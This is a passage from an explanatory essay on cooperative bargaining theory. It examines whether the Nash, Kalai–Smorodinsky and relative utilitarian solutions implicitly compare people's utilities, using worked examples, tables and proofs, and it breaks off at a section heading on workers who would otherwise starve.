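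The Institute for New Economic Thinking essay, which regards the percentage condition as a comparison, adds a second argument. Suppose Tracy shares a cake with either Dick or Ahmad. Both men want as much cake as possible, so they rank the possible shares identically, but their utility scales have different shapes. Tracy's share stays the same if the unit of Dick's scale changes, but not if Ahmad replaces Dick. The essay asks why this isn't an interpersonal comparison, and extends the point to any bargaining rule that sets two such expressions equal across people.

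I think this second argument proves too much. If Tracy were selling the cake, the price she could get would also depend on whether Dick or Ahmad was the buyer, but nobody would have compared anyone's welfare. The effect of the other person's identity on Tracy's share shows only that the rule responds to preferences. The percentage condition is better evidence, because it fixes how much of Tracy's gain an arbitrator should give up to increase Dick's.

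### Weights that make the gains equal

Shapley and the economist John Harsanyi developed a way to express this exchange rate as a pair of weights, one for each party. For the Nash solution, each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain at that solution, so the weights in the example are 1/8 for party 1 and 1/6 for party 2.

| Agreement | Party 1's weighted gain | Party 2's weighted gain | Weighted sum |
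| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

C has the largest weighted sum, and the parties' weighted gains at C are equal. If we measured utilities in these weighted units, C would be both the utilitarian and the egalitarian solution.

This always works. Let g₁* and g₂* be the gains at the Nash solution, and let g₁ and g₂ be the gains at any other feasible point. Because the parties can agree to lotteries, they can move a small fraction t of the way from the first point to the second. Party i's gain then changes by t(gᵢ − gᵢ*), and the sum of the logarithms changes at the rate

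(g₁ − g₁*)/g₁* + (g₂ − g₂*)/g₂*.

This can't be positive, because the sum was already at its maximum. Rearranging gives g₁/g₁* + g₂/g₂* ≤ 2. The left side is the weighted sum at the other point, and 2 is the weighted sum at the Nash solution. (The same inequality kept the feasible set inside the triangle in Nash's proof.)

The converse is also true. Suppose that, for some positive weights, an agreement has equal weighted gains and the largest weighted sum, s. Each weighted gain is then s/2, and their product is s²/4. At any other agreement that leaves nobody below the fallback, the weighted gains add up to at most s, so their product is at most s²/4. The agreement therefore maximizes the product of the weighted gains. That product is g₁g₂ times a positive constant, so the agreement also maximizes g₁g₂ and is the Nash solution.

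The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery fails this test. It mixes C and B, so it can have the largest weighted sum only if C and B tie, which requires party 2's weight to be twice party 1's. But the lottery gives each party an expected gain of 6.67, so with those weights party 2's weighted gain would be twice party 1's rather than equal to it.

### What "implicit in the solution" means

Shapley used this idea to solve games with any number of players. He accepts an outcome only if, under some set of scaling factors, it both shares the profit equitably and is efficient, meaning that it gives the largest total. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, describe the method as a thought experiment in which players can transfer utility to one another after we multiply it by certain factors. We work out what they would agree on, and accept the result only if they can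 reach it without any transfers.

With equal weights, the largest total in the example is 14, at C, and equal shares would be 7 each. Party 1 has 8 at C, so it would have to transfer one unit of utility to party 2. The parties can't transfer utility, and no agreement gives both of them 7, so we reject equal weights. With weights of 1/8 and 1/6, the largest weighted total is 2, and C already gives each party an equal share of 1.

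This is what Shapley means by comparisons "implicit in the solution". Nobody has to supply the weights, because we find them together with the outcome. Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, calls them "comparison weights", which the players or an arbitrator "use to compare utilities". He mentions Nash's solution as an instance of Shapley's method, which he then derives from axioms about the players' payoffs alone, in which the weights never appear. He notes that Shapley saw the weights as at least as important a part of the solution as the payoffs. Aumann prefers the term "reasonable compromise" and avoids the word "fair" because of its ethical connotations.

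Aumann compares the weights to market prices, and so do Kohlberg and Neyman. The price of wine in loaves of bread depends on what people own and want, and we don't conclude from it that a bottle of wine does someone as much good as the bread it costs. If the weights are like prices, the rate of 1.33 at C describes a trade-off within one bargain, and we can't infer anything about welfare from it.

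We can test this by removing C. The parties can then agree only on A, B or a lottery between them, and the Nash solution is an even lottery with gains of 5 each. One unit for party 2 now offsets exactly one unit for party 1. Neither party's preferences have changed, so the rate can't be a measure of how much good a unit does each of them. Kohlberg and Neyman add that with more than two players there may be several solutions, much as an economy may have several sets of prices that clear its markets. (In their games, smaller groups can also act together. If only a unanimous agreement counts, the Nash product still selects a single point.)

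So the textbook can fairly deny that the Nash solution contains a belief about welfare, but an arbitrator who calls the outcome fair still has to defend the rate. If the dose of antivenom is worth 1,000 to the hiker and 1 to the collector in comparable units, the coin toss gives them expected gains of 500 and 0.5, so the weights are 1/500 and 2. A unit of the hiker's welfare therefore gets one thousandth of the weight of a unit of the collector's. Nobody chose that ratio, but the hiker could reasonably ask the arbitrator to justify it.

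### What risk aversion costs a party

The rate also predictably favours some people over others. Suppose two people can divide £100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first gets x and has utility x, so she is risk neutral. The second gets y = 100 − x and has utility √y, so he is risk averse. A 1% increase in her money raises her utility by 1%, but a 1% increase in his raises his by only about 0.5%.

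At an equal split, moving £1 from him to her therefore raises her gain by about 2% and lowers his by about 1%, so the product rises. It stops rising when

1/x = 1/(2y),

which means x = 2y. She gets £66.70 and he gets £33.30, the same split as in the tariff example. If his utility were y^r, with r between 0 and 1, he would get r/(1 + r) of the money. With r = 0.1, which makes him very risk averse, that is about £9. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also penalizes risk aversion, though less in this case.

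This makes sense as a prediction, because someone who is afraid of ending up with nothing will concede more to avoid a breakdown. It is much less clear why an arbitrator should reproduce the effect. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking essay, it is doubtful that attitudes to risk can explain the division, and they certainly don't justify it. The award of £33.30 involves no risk. A bargainer's attitude to risk matters only because the talks might fail, and the talks can't fail if both people have agreed to accept the arbitrator's decision.

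Risk aversion can result from being poor as well as from taste, so the argument that people should bear the consequences of their own tastes does not always apply. Suppose two people have the same utility function, the square root of their total wealth, but one has £10,000 and the other has nothing. If they divide £100, the rich person's utility is almost a straight line over that range, and the Nash solution gives the rich person £66.63. The poor person gets half as much, despite having identical tastes, because an extra £100 hardly matters to the rich person.

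The penalty also depends on the theory of choice behind the utility numbers. In expected utility theory, the same curve describes a person's risk aversion and enters the Nash product. In Yaari's dual theory, attitudes to risk come from how people weigh probabilities, and the value of money stays proportional to its amount. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (2002) applies this theory to Nash's problem and to a game in which the parties take turns making offers. Risk aversion then affects the bargain only when its outcome is random, so a cautious person would not get less of a sum that is certain because of their caution.

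In *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining*, Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019) object that Nash's approach ignores everything about a dispute except the parties' attitudes to risk. They interpret the Nash product differently. In their account, a mediator can recommend an agreement but can't impose it, and estimates the probability that each party will accept. If the two decisions are independent, the probability that both accept is the product of the two probabilities, and the mediator recommends the agreement that maximizes it.

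This removes the puzzle about the exchange rate. Probabilities are already on a common scale, and a 1% rise in one offsets a 1% fall in the other because the mediator wants a deal and doesn't mind which party makes it more likely. Suppose the mediator thinks the first person would accept £x with probability x/100 and the second would accept £y with probability √(y/100). The arithmetic is the same as before, so the mediator recommends £66.70 for the first and £33.30 for the second. The person more willing to accept a small share therefore gets the smaller one. That is good advice if the aim is to get both people to accept, but it isn't a reason to call the division fair.

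### Defining the solution without utility numbers

A defender of the textbook can say that the weights, percentages and products all come from an unfortunate notation. If we can define the Nash solution without any of them, then they are outputs of a calculation and nobody has to compare anything to find the agreement. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, give such a definition. They start from the agreements themselves, described in physical terms, the event D of not agreeing, and each party's preferences over lotteries. Let px be the lottery that gives agreement x with probability p and D otherwise. An agreement y* is the solution if, for every agreement x and every probability p:

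- whenever party 1 prefers px to y*, party 2 likes py* at least as much as x;
- whenever party 2 prefers px to y*, party 1 likes py* at least as much as x.

We can read this as an argument between the parties. Party 1 demands x instead of y*, and would rather run a risk of 1 − p that the talks fail than settle for y*. Party 2 can answer that it would rather run the same risk by holding out for y* than accept x. The solution is the agreement that a party can always defend in this way.

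With expected utility, this is the agreement with the largest Nash product. To see why, set both parties' utility of D to 0, and suppose first that y* maximizes the product. If party 1 prefers px to y*, then p·u₁(x) > u₁(y*). Multiplying both sides by u₂(y*) gives

p·u₁(x)·u₂(y*) > u₁(y*)·u₂(y*) ≥ u₁(x)·u₂(x),

where the second step holds because y* has the largest product. Dividing by u₁(x) gives p·u₂(y*) > u₂(x), so party 2 has its answer. The same steps work with the parties swapped.

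Now suppose that y* satisfies the condition. An agreement x can have a larger product than y* only if someone, say party 1, prefers x to y*. Party 1 then prefers px to y* for every p above u₁(y*)/u₁(x), so the condition gives p·u₂(y*) ≥ u₂(x) for every such p. Letting p fall to that ratio gives u₁(y*)·u₂(y*) ≥ u₁(x)·u₂(x), so x doesn't have a larger product.

In the example, let K be the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, which is worth 6.67 to each party.

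- Party 1 gets 8 from C and 6.67 from K. It would risk a breakdown with a probability of up to 16.7% to get C instead of K, since 0.833 × 8 = 6.67.
- Party 2 gets 6 from C and 6.67 from K. It would risk a breakdown with a probability of up to 10% to get K instead of C, since 0.9 × 6.67 = 6.

If K is proposed, party 1 can demand C at a risk of 12%, and party 2 would rather accept C than hold out for K at that risk, so K is not the solution. If C is proposed, party 2 can demand K only at a risk below 10%, and party 1 would hold out for C at any such risk.

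Rubinstein and colleagues prefer this definition because it states the solution in everyday language and extends to people whose choices violate expected utility theory. It also shows why risk aversion hurts a bargainer, since someone who fears a breakdown can't credibly hold out for much.

The Nash solution already met the input sense of "no comparison", one of the three senses, and under this definition it also largely meets the procedural sense. To apply the definition, we ask each party only about its own choices between agreements and lotteries, and we never multiply or add different people's utilities.

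But the same p appears in both halves of each condition. *Nash Bargaining Solution* (2025), a set of class notes, discusses why the risk has to be the same for both parties, which several students had asked. Symmetry requires it. If the risks may differ in a fixed way, we get the weighted Nash solutions instead. For example, if party 1 has a weight of 2/3 and backs a demand with a 10% risk of breakdown, party 2 can answer that demand only if party 2 would hold out at a 19% risk. So the definition does compare the parties, by the largest risk of breakdown each would accept. That isn't a comparison of welfare, but someone still has to decide that equal risks count equally.

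The definition doesn't solve the problem with the result sense. An arbitrator who recommends C over K can now explain that party 1 would run a greater risk for C than party 2 would for K. But to call C fair for that reason, the arbitrator has to believe that being willing to run a greater risk gives someone a better claim. If the person with £10,000 and the person with nothing start from an equal split, the rich person would accept a 17% risk of breakdown to get £60 instead of £50. The poor person would accept a risk of only about 11% to keep £50 instead of getting £40, because a breakdown would leave them with no money.

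## The ideal point as a common measure in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

We had to work out the Nash solution's exchange rate from its formula, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has one in its definition. It compares the parties by the fraction each gets of its largest possible gain. To calculate it, we first apply a zero–one normalization, subtracting each party's fallback from its utilities and dividing by its largest possible gain, so that its fallback becomes 0 and its best outcome becomes 1. We then apply the egalitarian solution, which makes the rescaled gains equal.

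In the example, the first step turns A, C and B into (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), whether or not we multiply party 2's utilities by 10. Equalizing the rescaled gains then gives each party 2/3, from the same lottery as before. Because the first step removes the effect of any change of units, the second step can use a solution that isn't scale invariant.

The egalitarian solution needs comparable units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gets them from its normalization, which counts party 1's move from fallback to best outcome as equal in size to party 2's. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, writes that a rule with this normalization is "effectively legislating" that the parties' fallbacks are morally equivalent and that their best outcomes are too. He says this about relative utilitarianism, which uses the same normalization but adds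 the rescaled gains instead of equalizing them. He calls the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution "relative egalitarian", and *On relative egalitarianism* reports that Kalai and Smorodinsky are generally credited with the first modern formulation of the idea.

Nakamura (2025) points out in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* that we can also write the Nash solution with normalized gains. This only changes the units, which doesn't affect the Nash solution, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would become a different rule without the normalization.

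### Gauthier's relative concessions

The philosopher David Gauthier used the same arithmetic in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which argues that rational people would agree to moral constraints on how they pursue their interests. In his account, each bargainer starts by claiming the most they could get and then makes concessions. A bargainer's relative concession is what they give up, divided by what they would give up if they ended with nothing beyond their fallback:

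(aᵢ − xᵢ)/(aᵢ − dᵢ).

At C, party 1 concedes 2 out of 10 and party 2 concedes 4 out of 10. Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the agreement at which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. In the example, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, where each party concedes one third. With two parties the rules always agree, because a party's relative concession is 1 minus the fraction of its largest gain that it receives. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* describes the greatest equal relative advantage and the smallest equal relative concession as twins. (With more than two people, Gauthier doesn't let anyone claim benefits that the others could produce without them, so the claims can differ from the ideal point.)

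Gauthier holds that comparing relative concessions requires no interpersonal comparison of utility. A relative concession is a ratio of two differences on one person's scale, so the unit cancels. We can say that party 2 concedes twice as large a share as party 1 at C without knowing whose loss is worse. He adds that nobody can expect another rational person to make a concession if they would refuse to make a similar one themselves.

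He is right that the arbitrator doesn't need comparable units as an input. But the argument from rationality depends on what makes two concessions similar, and there is more than one unit-free way to compare them. Suppose the parties are choosing between C and the lottery. Party 2 can object that at C it concedes 40% of its claim and party 1 only 20%. Party 1 can reply that it would lose 16.7% of its gain by giving up C, while party 2 would lose only 10% by giving up the lottery, which is the comparison behind the Nash solution. Neither measure depends on the units, so to prefer Gauthier's we need a reason to measure concessions against a party's best outcome.

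### Hausman's argument for the zero–one rule

Daniel Hausman offers such a reason in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), although he uses it to attack a theory of welfare, not to defend a bargaining rule. He considers the view that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it to be, whatever they feel about it. On this view, a utility number records only how high an outcome stands on a person's own scale of preferences.

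Suppose Ira and Jill are each in the worst situation on their own scales. If someone says that Jill is even worse off than Ira, Hausman replies that they must mean something other than preference satisfaction, such as her misery, because neither person's preferences are satisfied at all. The same reasoning applies if both are in their best situations. Once we set the bottom of each scale to 0 and the top to 1, each person's choices among lotteries determine the values in between. So if we take the preference-satisfaction view literally, the zero–one rule is the only correct way to compare how well satisfied two people's preferences are. Hausman's argument doesn't appeal to fairness, but it requires each person's scale to have a top and a bottom, since otherwise every outcome is infinitely far from both ends.

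Hausman then argues that the rule gives unacceptable answers. Suppose Ira and Jill live equally comfortable lives, but Jill can imagine far greater happiness than Ira can. Her life might be at 0.4 on her scale and his at 0.8 on his, so under the rule she would be worse off because of her imagination. Likewise, someone good at imagining horrors would be better off. Hausman concludes that we should stop identifying welfare with preference satisfaction.

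Weintraub (1996), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a critical note on Hausman's article, finds three premises in this argument:

1. The zero–one rule is the only way to compare preferences.
2. The zero–one rule is unfair.
3. A conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

She replies that Hausman's arguments for the first premise fail, and that the third premise, if it is correct, could undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. The second reply is somewhat persuasive. Someone who thinks that welfare consists in pleasure also has to compare people, and Robbins argued that we can't compare their satisfactions. If the lack of acceptable comparisons refutes the preference view, it might refute the pleasure view too.

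The first premise depends on whether there is anything more to a preference than its place on a scale. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, defines utility as the strength of a preference. He points out that even on identical zero–one scales, one person might want their favourite option ten times as strongly as another wants theirs, just as two full glasses can hold different amounts of water. Hausman would answer that preferences can be more or less fully satisfied, but that there is no further quantity to compare. That may be the correct reading of the preference view, but it makes it harder to see why an arbitrator should care about preference satisfaction alone.

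Even if Hausman's first premise is true, it doesn't support the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. His scale covers all of a person's preferences, including those about outcomes the negotiators can't bring about, but the bargaining solution uses only feasible outcomes that leave nobody below their fallback. Hausman distinguishes his rule from scaling by feasible outcomes and from Gauthier's relative concessions.

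The two scales can differ greatly. Suppose that on Hausman's scale Jill's fallback is 0.50 and the best she can get from the bargain is 0.51, while Ira's figures are 0.20 and 0.80. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treats her possible gain of 0.01 as equal to his possible gain of 0.60. If Hausman is right about what preference satisfaction is, this understates how much of it Ira has at stake, relative to Jill, by a factor of 60.

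Rossi takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that shows the same difference. Two children, Adam and Eve, are choosing between clam chowder and tomato soup for lunch. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to the chowder. They agree on the chowder. If we normalize over the two soups alone, each child's favourite gets a 1 and the other soup gets a 0, so the soups tie. On a scale covering all the foods they know, the two soups might be far apart for Adam and close together for Eve, which would fit the children's own reason for choosing the chowder.

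### When one party's best outcome improves

Because feasible outcomes set the standard, the exchange rate also changes when the options change. Suppose B becomes more attractive to party 2, giving the parties (0, 12) instead of (0, 10), while A and C stay the same.

The Nash solution stays at C because party 2 gets 12 − 0.75u₁ on the new line from C to B, and the product u₁(12 − 0.75u₁) rises until u₁ = 8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes because the ideal point moves from (10, 10) to (10, 12), so party 2's utility must now be 1.2 times party 1's. Setting 1.2u₁ = 12 − 0.75u₁ gives u₁ = 6.15 and u₂ = 7.38. The parties get these utilities from a lottery with probability 10/13 of C and 3/13 of B, and each concedes 38% of its largest gain instead of 33%.

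Party 2 would have gained even if the lottery had stayed the same. With probability 5/6 of C and 1/6 of B, party 2 would now get 7 instead of 6.67, and party 1 would still get 6.67. But 7 is only 58% of party 2's new maximum, while 6.67 is 67% of party 1's maximum. The solution therefore gives B a higher probability, which lowers party 1's utility to 6.15. Party 1 loses because B, which gives it nothing, has become better for party 2.

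The next table adds a third version, in which B is worth 16 to party 2, and includes the relative utilitarian solution.

| Utilities at B | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 10) | (8, 6) | (6.67, 6.67) | (8, 6) |
| (0, 12) | (8, 6) | (6.15, 7.38) | (8, 6) |
| (0, 16) | (6.4, 8) | (5.61, 8.98) | (8, 6) |

The Nash solution also depends on B. It stays at C until B is worth more than 12 to party 2, and then it too moves in party 2's favour, because the line from C to B has become steeper and party 2 gains more for each unit that party 1 gives up.

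Nakamura explains why a bargaining theorist might want party 2's best outcome to count. If someone's best option improves or disappears, the balance of bargaining power may change, and Nash's independence condition prevents a solution from responding to some of these changes. Nakamura therefore studies a weaker condition, which requires consistent choices across two problems only when each player's maximum utility is the same in both. The solutions that satisfy it, along with some standard axioms, form a family with Nash's at one extreme and Kalai and Smorodinsky's at the other.

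This may be a good reason to predict that party 2 will do better. Nakamura adds that when we already have a welfare function from outside the bargain, the criticism of Nash's condition no longer holds and scale invariance becomes the questionable axiom. An arbitrator deciding whether party 1 should give up another half unit is closer to that case. Party 1's claim to a good outcome doesn't obviously weaken because B has improved, and the monotonicity condition that Kalai and Smorodinsky use instead of independence requires only that party 2 not lose from the change. Someone also has to decide which outcomes are feasible, as would happen if several groups shared one AI model and each described its own best case.

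### Adding the normalized gains

In all three versions of the example, the relative utilitarian solution picks C. With B at (0, 12), the normalized gains at C are 0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 1.3, compared with 1 at A or B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery gives each party about 0.615, for a total of about 1.23. Both solutions use the same exchange rate but recommend different agreements, so an arbitrator who accepts that the parties' largest gains are equal in size must still choose between the largest total and the most equal shares. Rachmilevitch (2015), in *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem*, reports that for two parties the Nash solution always selects a point between the other two solutions, as it does in the last row of the table.

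Pivato gives two arguments for adding. In the first, he imagines an arbitrator who ranks whole bargaining solutions, meaning rules for every possible problem, and whose ranking satisfies three axioms:

- **Global Pareto.** If one solution is never worse for anybody than another and is sometimes better, the arbitrator prefers it.
- **Strong linearity.** If the arbitrator prefers one solution to another, mixing both with the same third solution doesn't reverse the preference, even if the mixing probability varies from problem to problem.
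- **Dictatorship indifference.** The arbitrator is indifferent between always giving party 1 its best outcome and always giving party 2 its best outcome.

He proves that relative utilitarianism is the only solution that never ranks below another under any such ranking. If the ranking can compare every pair of solutions, relative utilitarianism comes first.

In the original example, a 5/7 chance of C, with the fallback otherwise, gives the parties expected utilities of 5.71 and 4.29, the same as a lottery between A and B, the two dictators' outcomes. A 3/4 chance of the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, again with the fallback otherwise, gives them the same expected utilities as an even lottery between A and B. If the arbitrator is indifferent between A and B, all lotteries between them are equally good, so a 5/7 chance of C is worth as much to the arbitrator as a 3/4 chance of the Kalai–Smorodinsky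 lottery. C must therefore be better, since a smaller chance of it is worth as much.

The argument depends on the indifference between A and B, which restates the normalization. Dictatorship indifference seems reasonable for general policies, because an arbitrator who knows nothing about future cases has no reason to favour party 1 over party 2. But strong linearity extends it to each case separately, since we can set the mixing probability to 1 for one problem and 0 for all others. An arbitrator who satisfies both axioms must therefore be indifferent between giving the antivenom to the hiker and giving it to the collector.

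In the second argument, a society chooses one solution to apply to a long random series of future bargains, and everyone expects to occupy each role equally often. Pivato shows that, for certain kinds of random series, each person's first choice would be the ordinary utilitarian solution, but they would choose relative utilitarianism if only scale-invariant solutions were available. This makes relative utilitarianism a second-best rule for people who can't compare utilities directly, and suggests that they would use better comparisons if they had them.

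Peitler derives the same solution, relative utilitarianism, in a different way. He adds two axioms about lotteries to scale invariance, efficiency and weakened forms of symmetry and independence. If a solution selects an agreement when lotteries are impossible, it must still select it when they become possible. If it selects two agreements, it must also select every feasible lottery between them. Both axioms follow from the idea that an arbitrator's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Only relative utilitarianism satisfies these two axioms together with the other conditions.

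The example shows how the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula can violate the first of these axioms. If the parties can choose only among A, B and C, without lotteries, the rule selects C because its minimum fraction is 60%, compared with 0% for A and B. If they can also use lotteries, the rule selects a mixture of C and B instead of C. Peitler's objection to tossing a coin for the antivenom applies here too.

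This is a reason not to equalize expected shares if we accept Peitler's standard of rationality, though someone who values equal chances for their own sake will reject that standard. It doesn't justify the normalization itself, because Peitler assumes scale invariance and a form of symmetry, which together make the largest gains count equally. He also doesn't require the arbitrator to have the same preferences in every problem, so the trade-off between two people's utilities can change whenever their options change.

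### Equal ranges or equal variances

The worst and best outcomes are only two features of a utility scale. Amartya Sen argued against the zero–one rule by proposing an equally symmetric alternative, in which each person's worst option gets 0 and the utilities of all the options add up to 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord study rules of this kind in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly ask how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against one another, but they present comparisons between people as formally the same problem.

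They judge the rules by a principle of equal say, which, applied to people, means that everyone should have the same influence over what the group does. Sen's rule fails because it gives different amounts of influence to people with mirror-image preferences, such as someone who finds nearly all options good and a few terrible, and someone who finds nearly all options bad and a few wonderful.

The zero–one rule treats these two people alike but goes wrong in another case. Suppose one person rates five outcomes at 0 and five at 1, while another rates one at 0, one at 1 and eight close to 0.5. Their ranges are equal, but in most choices between two outcomes, the first person has either the full range or nothing at stake, while the second has very little, so the first person usually decides. MacAskill and his co-authors describe a similar case with moral theories. Sophie is 99% confident in a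 form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, where ten billion lives of agony are at the bottom. She gives 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, and she shouldn't lie to a murderer even to save her family.

They tentatively favour giving everyone's utilities the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 0.5 for the first person above and about 0.22 for the second, so this rule multiplies the second person's utilities by about 2.2 relative to the first's. The small differences among the eight middling outcomes then count for more.

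Equal-variance normalization is also scale invariant, since changing the unit of a scale changes its standard deviation by the same factor. In the original example, if we count A, C and B once each, the standard deviations are 4.32 for party 1 and 4.11 for party 2. One unit for party 2 then offsets 1.05 units for party 1, and equalizing gains measured in standard deviations gives (6.89, 6.55) instead of (6.67, 6.67). The difference is small here, but it comes entirely from the choice of normalization.

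The new rule also has a difficulty that the old one lacks, because calculating a variance requires us to decide how much each option counts. If we listed ten slightly different versions of A, the rate would fall from 1.05 to about 0.90, although nobody's preferences had changed and nothing new was available. For moral theories, MacAskill and colleagues suggest weighting options by the decision-maker's fundamental prior beliefs about which options they might face. Two parties to a bargain may not share such beliefs, and an arbitrator would have to choose some for them.

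Both rules also require a choice of which options to cover. A narrow normalization uses only the options in the present decision, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does, while a broad one covers all the decisions a person might face. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the broad version because it allows a decision to matter more to one side than to the other. They also show that narrow rules can produce cycles. The zero–one rule can do so with only three people. When there are two options, each person's favourite gets a 1 and the other gets a 0, so adding the normalized utilities is the same as taking a majority vote. Suppose the first person ranks X over Y over Z, the second Y over Z over X, and the third Z over X over Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one.

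Broad normalization is much harder to apply, because it requires knowing where each option stands among everything that might ever be on offer. It also loses some of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's appeal to an arbitrator, who can usually find out what the parties could get from this bargain but not what they could get from life as a whole.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an informal account by a collaborator on the variance work, also distinguishes normalizations that rescale each person's utilities using only that person's utilities from those it calls collective, where the scale depends on everyone's utilities together. It classes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as collective. For example, if party 2's fallback rose from 0 to 3, the most that party 1 could get without leaving party 2 below that fallback would fall from 10 to 9. Party 1's utilities would then be scaled differently,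 although nothing about party 1 had changed. The account also says that the search for a principled individual normalization failed "in a certain sense".

What could justify one normalization over another depends on what it is for. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three possible aims:

- A normalization might state how people's utilities actually compare. Equal ranges would then have to correspond to equal amounts of something, and outside Hausman's literal reading of the preference view there is little reason to expect this. A change in what is on the table certainly can't alter how much a given improvement does for someone.
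- It might set aside true comparisons for the sake of fairness, so that one person with extreme preferences doesn't decide everything. This is a more natural aim for people than for moral theories, because we can't be unfair to a theory. But it concerns equal influence, and equal influence over a decision isn't the same as equal benefit from it.
- It might provide a common scale for reaching an agreement when there is no fact about how the utilities compare. In that case, the rule doesn't need to be true, but the parties still need a reason to accept it over the others.

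### Whether normalization can settle the comparison by convention

List argues that such reasons are available even if no evidence could ever settle how people's utilities compare. He starts from W. V. Quine's argument about translation. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. We would translate this as "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit the speaker's behavior just as well if we changed other dictionary entries to match. Quine still thought translation was possible. We choose one of the schemes that fit, guided by simplicity and long-standing convention, and questions of meaning then have answers.

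List says utilities are similar. A person who behaves just like everyone else might feel everything a thousand times as strongly without their behaviour revealing it. List describes two non-arbitrary ways to choose among the possibilities.

One way to compare people's utilities is to use evidence besides their choices, such as facial expressions, what they say or how their brains respond, and to assume that the same signs indicate the same utility in everyone. John Harsanyi defended this assumption as good scientific method, because it is unwarranted to suppose a hidden difference between people who look alike in every respect. Rossi objects that the assumption doesn't help explain anyone's behaviour, since each person acts on their own preferences however these compare with other people's. This objection counts against treating the comparison as a discovery, but it is less of a problem for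 List, who needs only a reasonable way to choose among schemes that fit the evidence equally well.

The other way is to make a moral judgment about particular states. For example, we could decide that moving from severe deprivation to having all one needs counts as the same gain for everyone. Together with people's choices among lotteries, this judgment gives their utilities a common unit, so they belong in the row of List's table where comparisons of units are meaningful. List allows the two states to differ from person to person, since people can need different things.

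The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has this form. If each party's lower state is the fallback and its upper state is its best feasible outcome, List's condition requires the difference between them to be equal for everyone, which is the zero–one normalization. So the normalization can be a convention of the kind List has in mind. But his argument also requires the states to be morally significant, and being the best outcome in a particular bargain doesn't make a state significant. A translation convention is useful partly because a word keeps its meaning from one conversation to the next, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky unit for party 2 changed when B improved.

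In some bargains, there is good reason to count each person's best outcome as the same gain. If two sisters inherit a house and each has an equal claim to all of it, counting the whole house as the same gain for each reflects those claims, even if one sister would enjoy it more. The hiker and the collector have no history that gives them equal claims. If we used scales running from severe deprivation to having all they need, the dose would move the hiker most of the way up his scale and the collector hardly at all.

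## The disagreement point as a common zero

Both solutions measure each party's gains from its fallback, so the zero of each scale is not arbitrary. We can still change the unit of a party's gains, but adding a constant would wrongly give the party a nonzero gain if the talks fail. Both parties' gains therefore share a zero, which List's third kind of interpersonal comparison requires.

But List's zero has to have the same significance for everyone, and two people's fallbacks don't have the same significance merely because each is what that person gets without a deal. A bargaining solution gives the fallbacks the same significance by treating them alike.

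Using the disagreement point as a common zero doesn't treat the parties as equally well off. Suppose we could compare their welfare and found that their fallbacks put party 1 at 50 and party 2 at 5. Agreement C, with gains of 8 and 6, takes them to 58 and 11. Both solutions would select the same agreement if the starting levels were 5 and 50 instead, because they depend only on gains over the fallback. They assume only that the difference of 45 gives party 2 no greater claim to the benefits of the agreement. This assumption is easy to accept for two companies negotiating a licence, but much harder for a landlord and a homeless family.

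### Raising one party's fallback

Suppose party 2 finds a better alternative to an agreement, which raises its fallback from 0 to 3. The three possible agreements stay the same.

| Solution | Fallback (0, 0) | Fallback (0, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | (8, 6) | (7, 6.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.67, 6.67) | (5.48, 7.26) |
| Egalitarian | (6.67, 6.67) | (4.67, 7.67) |
| Utilitarian | (8, 6) | (8, 6) |

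The largest possible gains are now 9 for party 1 and 7 for party 2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets u₁/9 equal to (u₂ − 3)/7 on the line from C to B, which gives each party 61% of its largest gain.

For the Nash solution, the product on that line is now u₁(7 − u₁/2), which is largest at u₁ = 7. The solution moves away from C because the exchange rate has changed. Party 2 needs the agreement less now that its gain at C has fallen from 6 to 3, so its units count for more. Since 1% of its gain is half as large as before, one unit for party 2 now offsets 2.67 units for party 1 instead of 1.33. Moving from C towards B means party 1 loses two units for every unit party 2 gets, which is justified at the new rate but wasn't at the old one.

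The fallback is a floor below which no party should end up, and the solutions also measure gains from it. Here the floor makes no difference, since C already gives party 2 twice its new fallback. The whole change comes from measuring party 2's gain from 3 instead of 0. To respect the floor, we only need to know whether a party prefers an outcome to its fallback. Measuring gains from the fallback also gives a party a larger share when its fallback improves.

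### Workers who would otherwise starve

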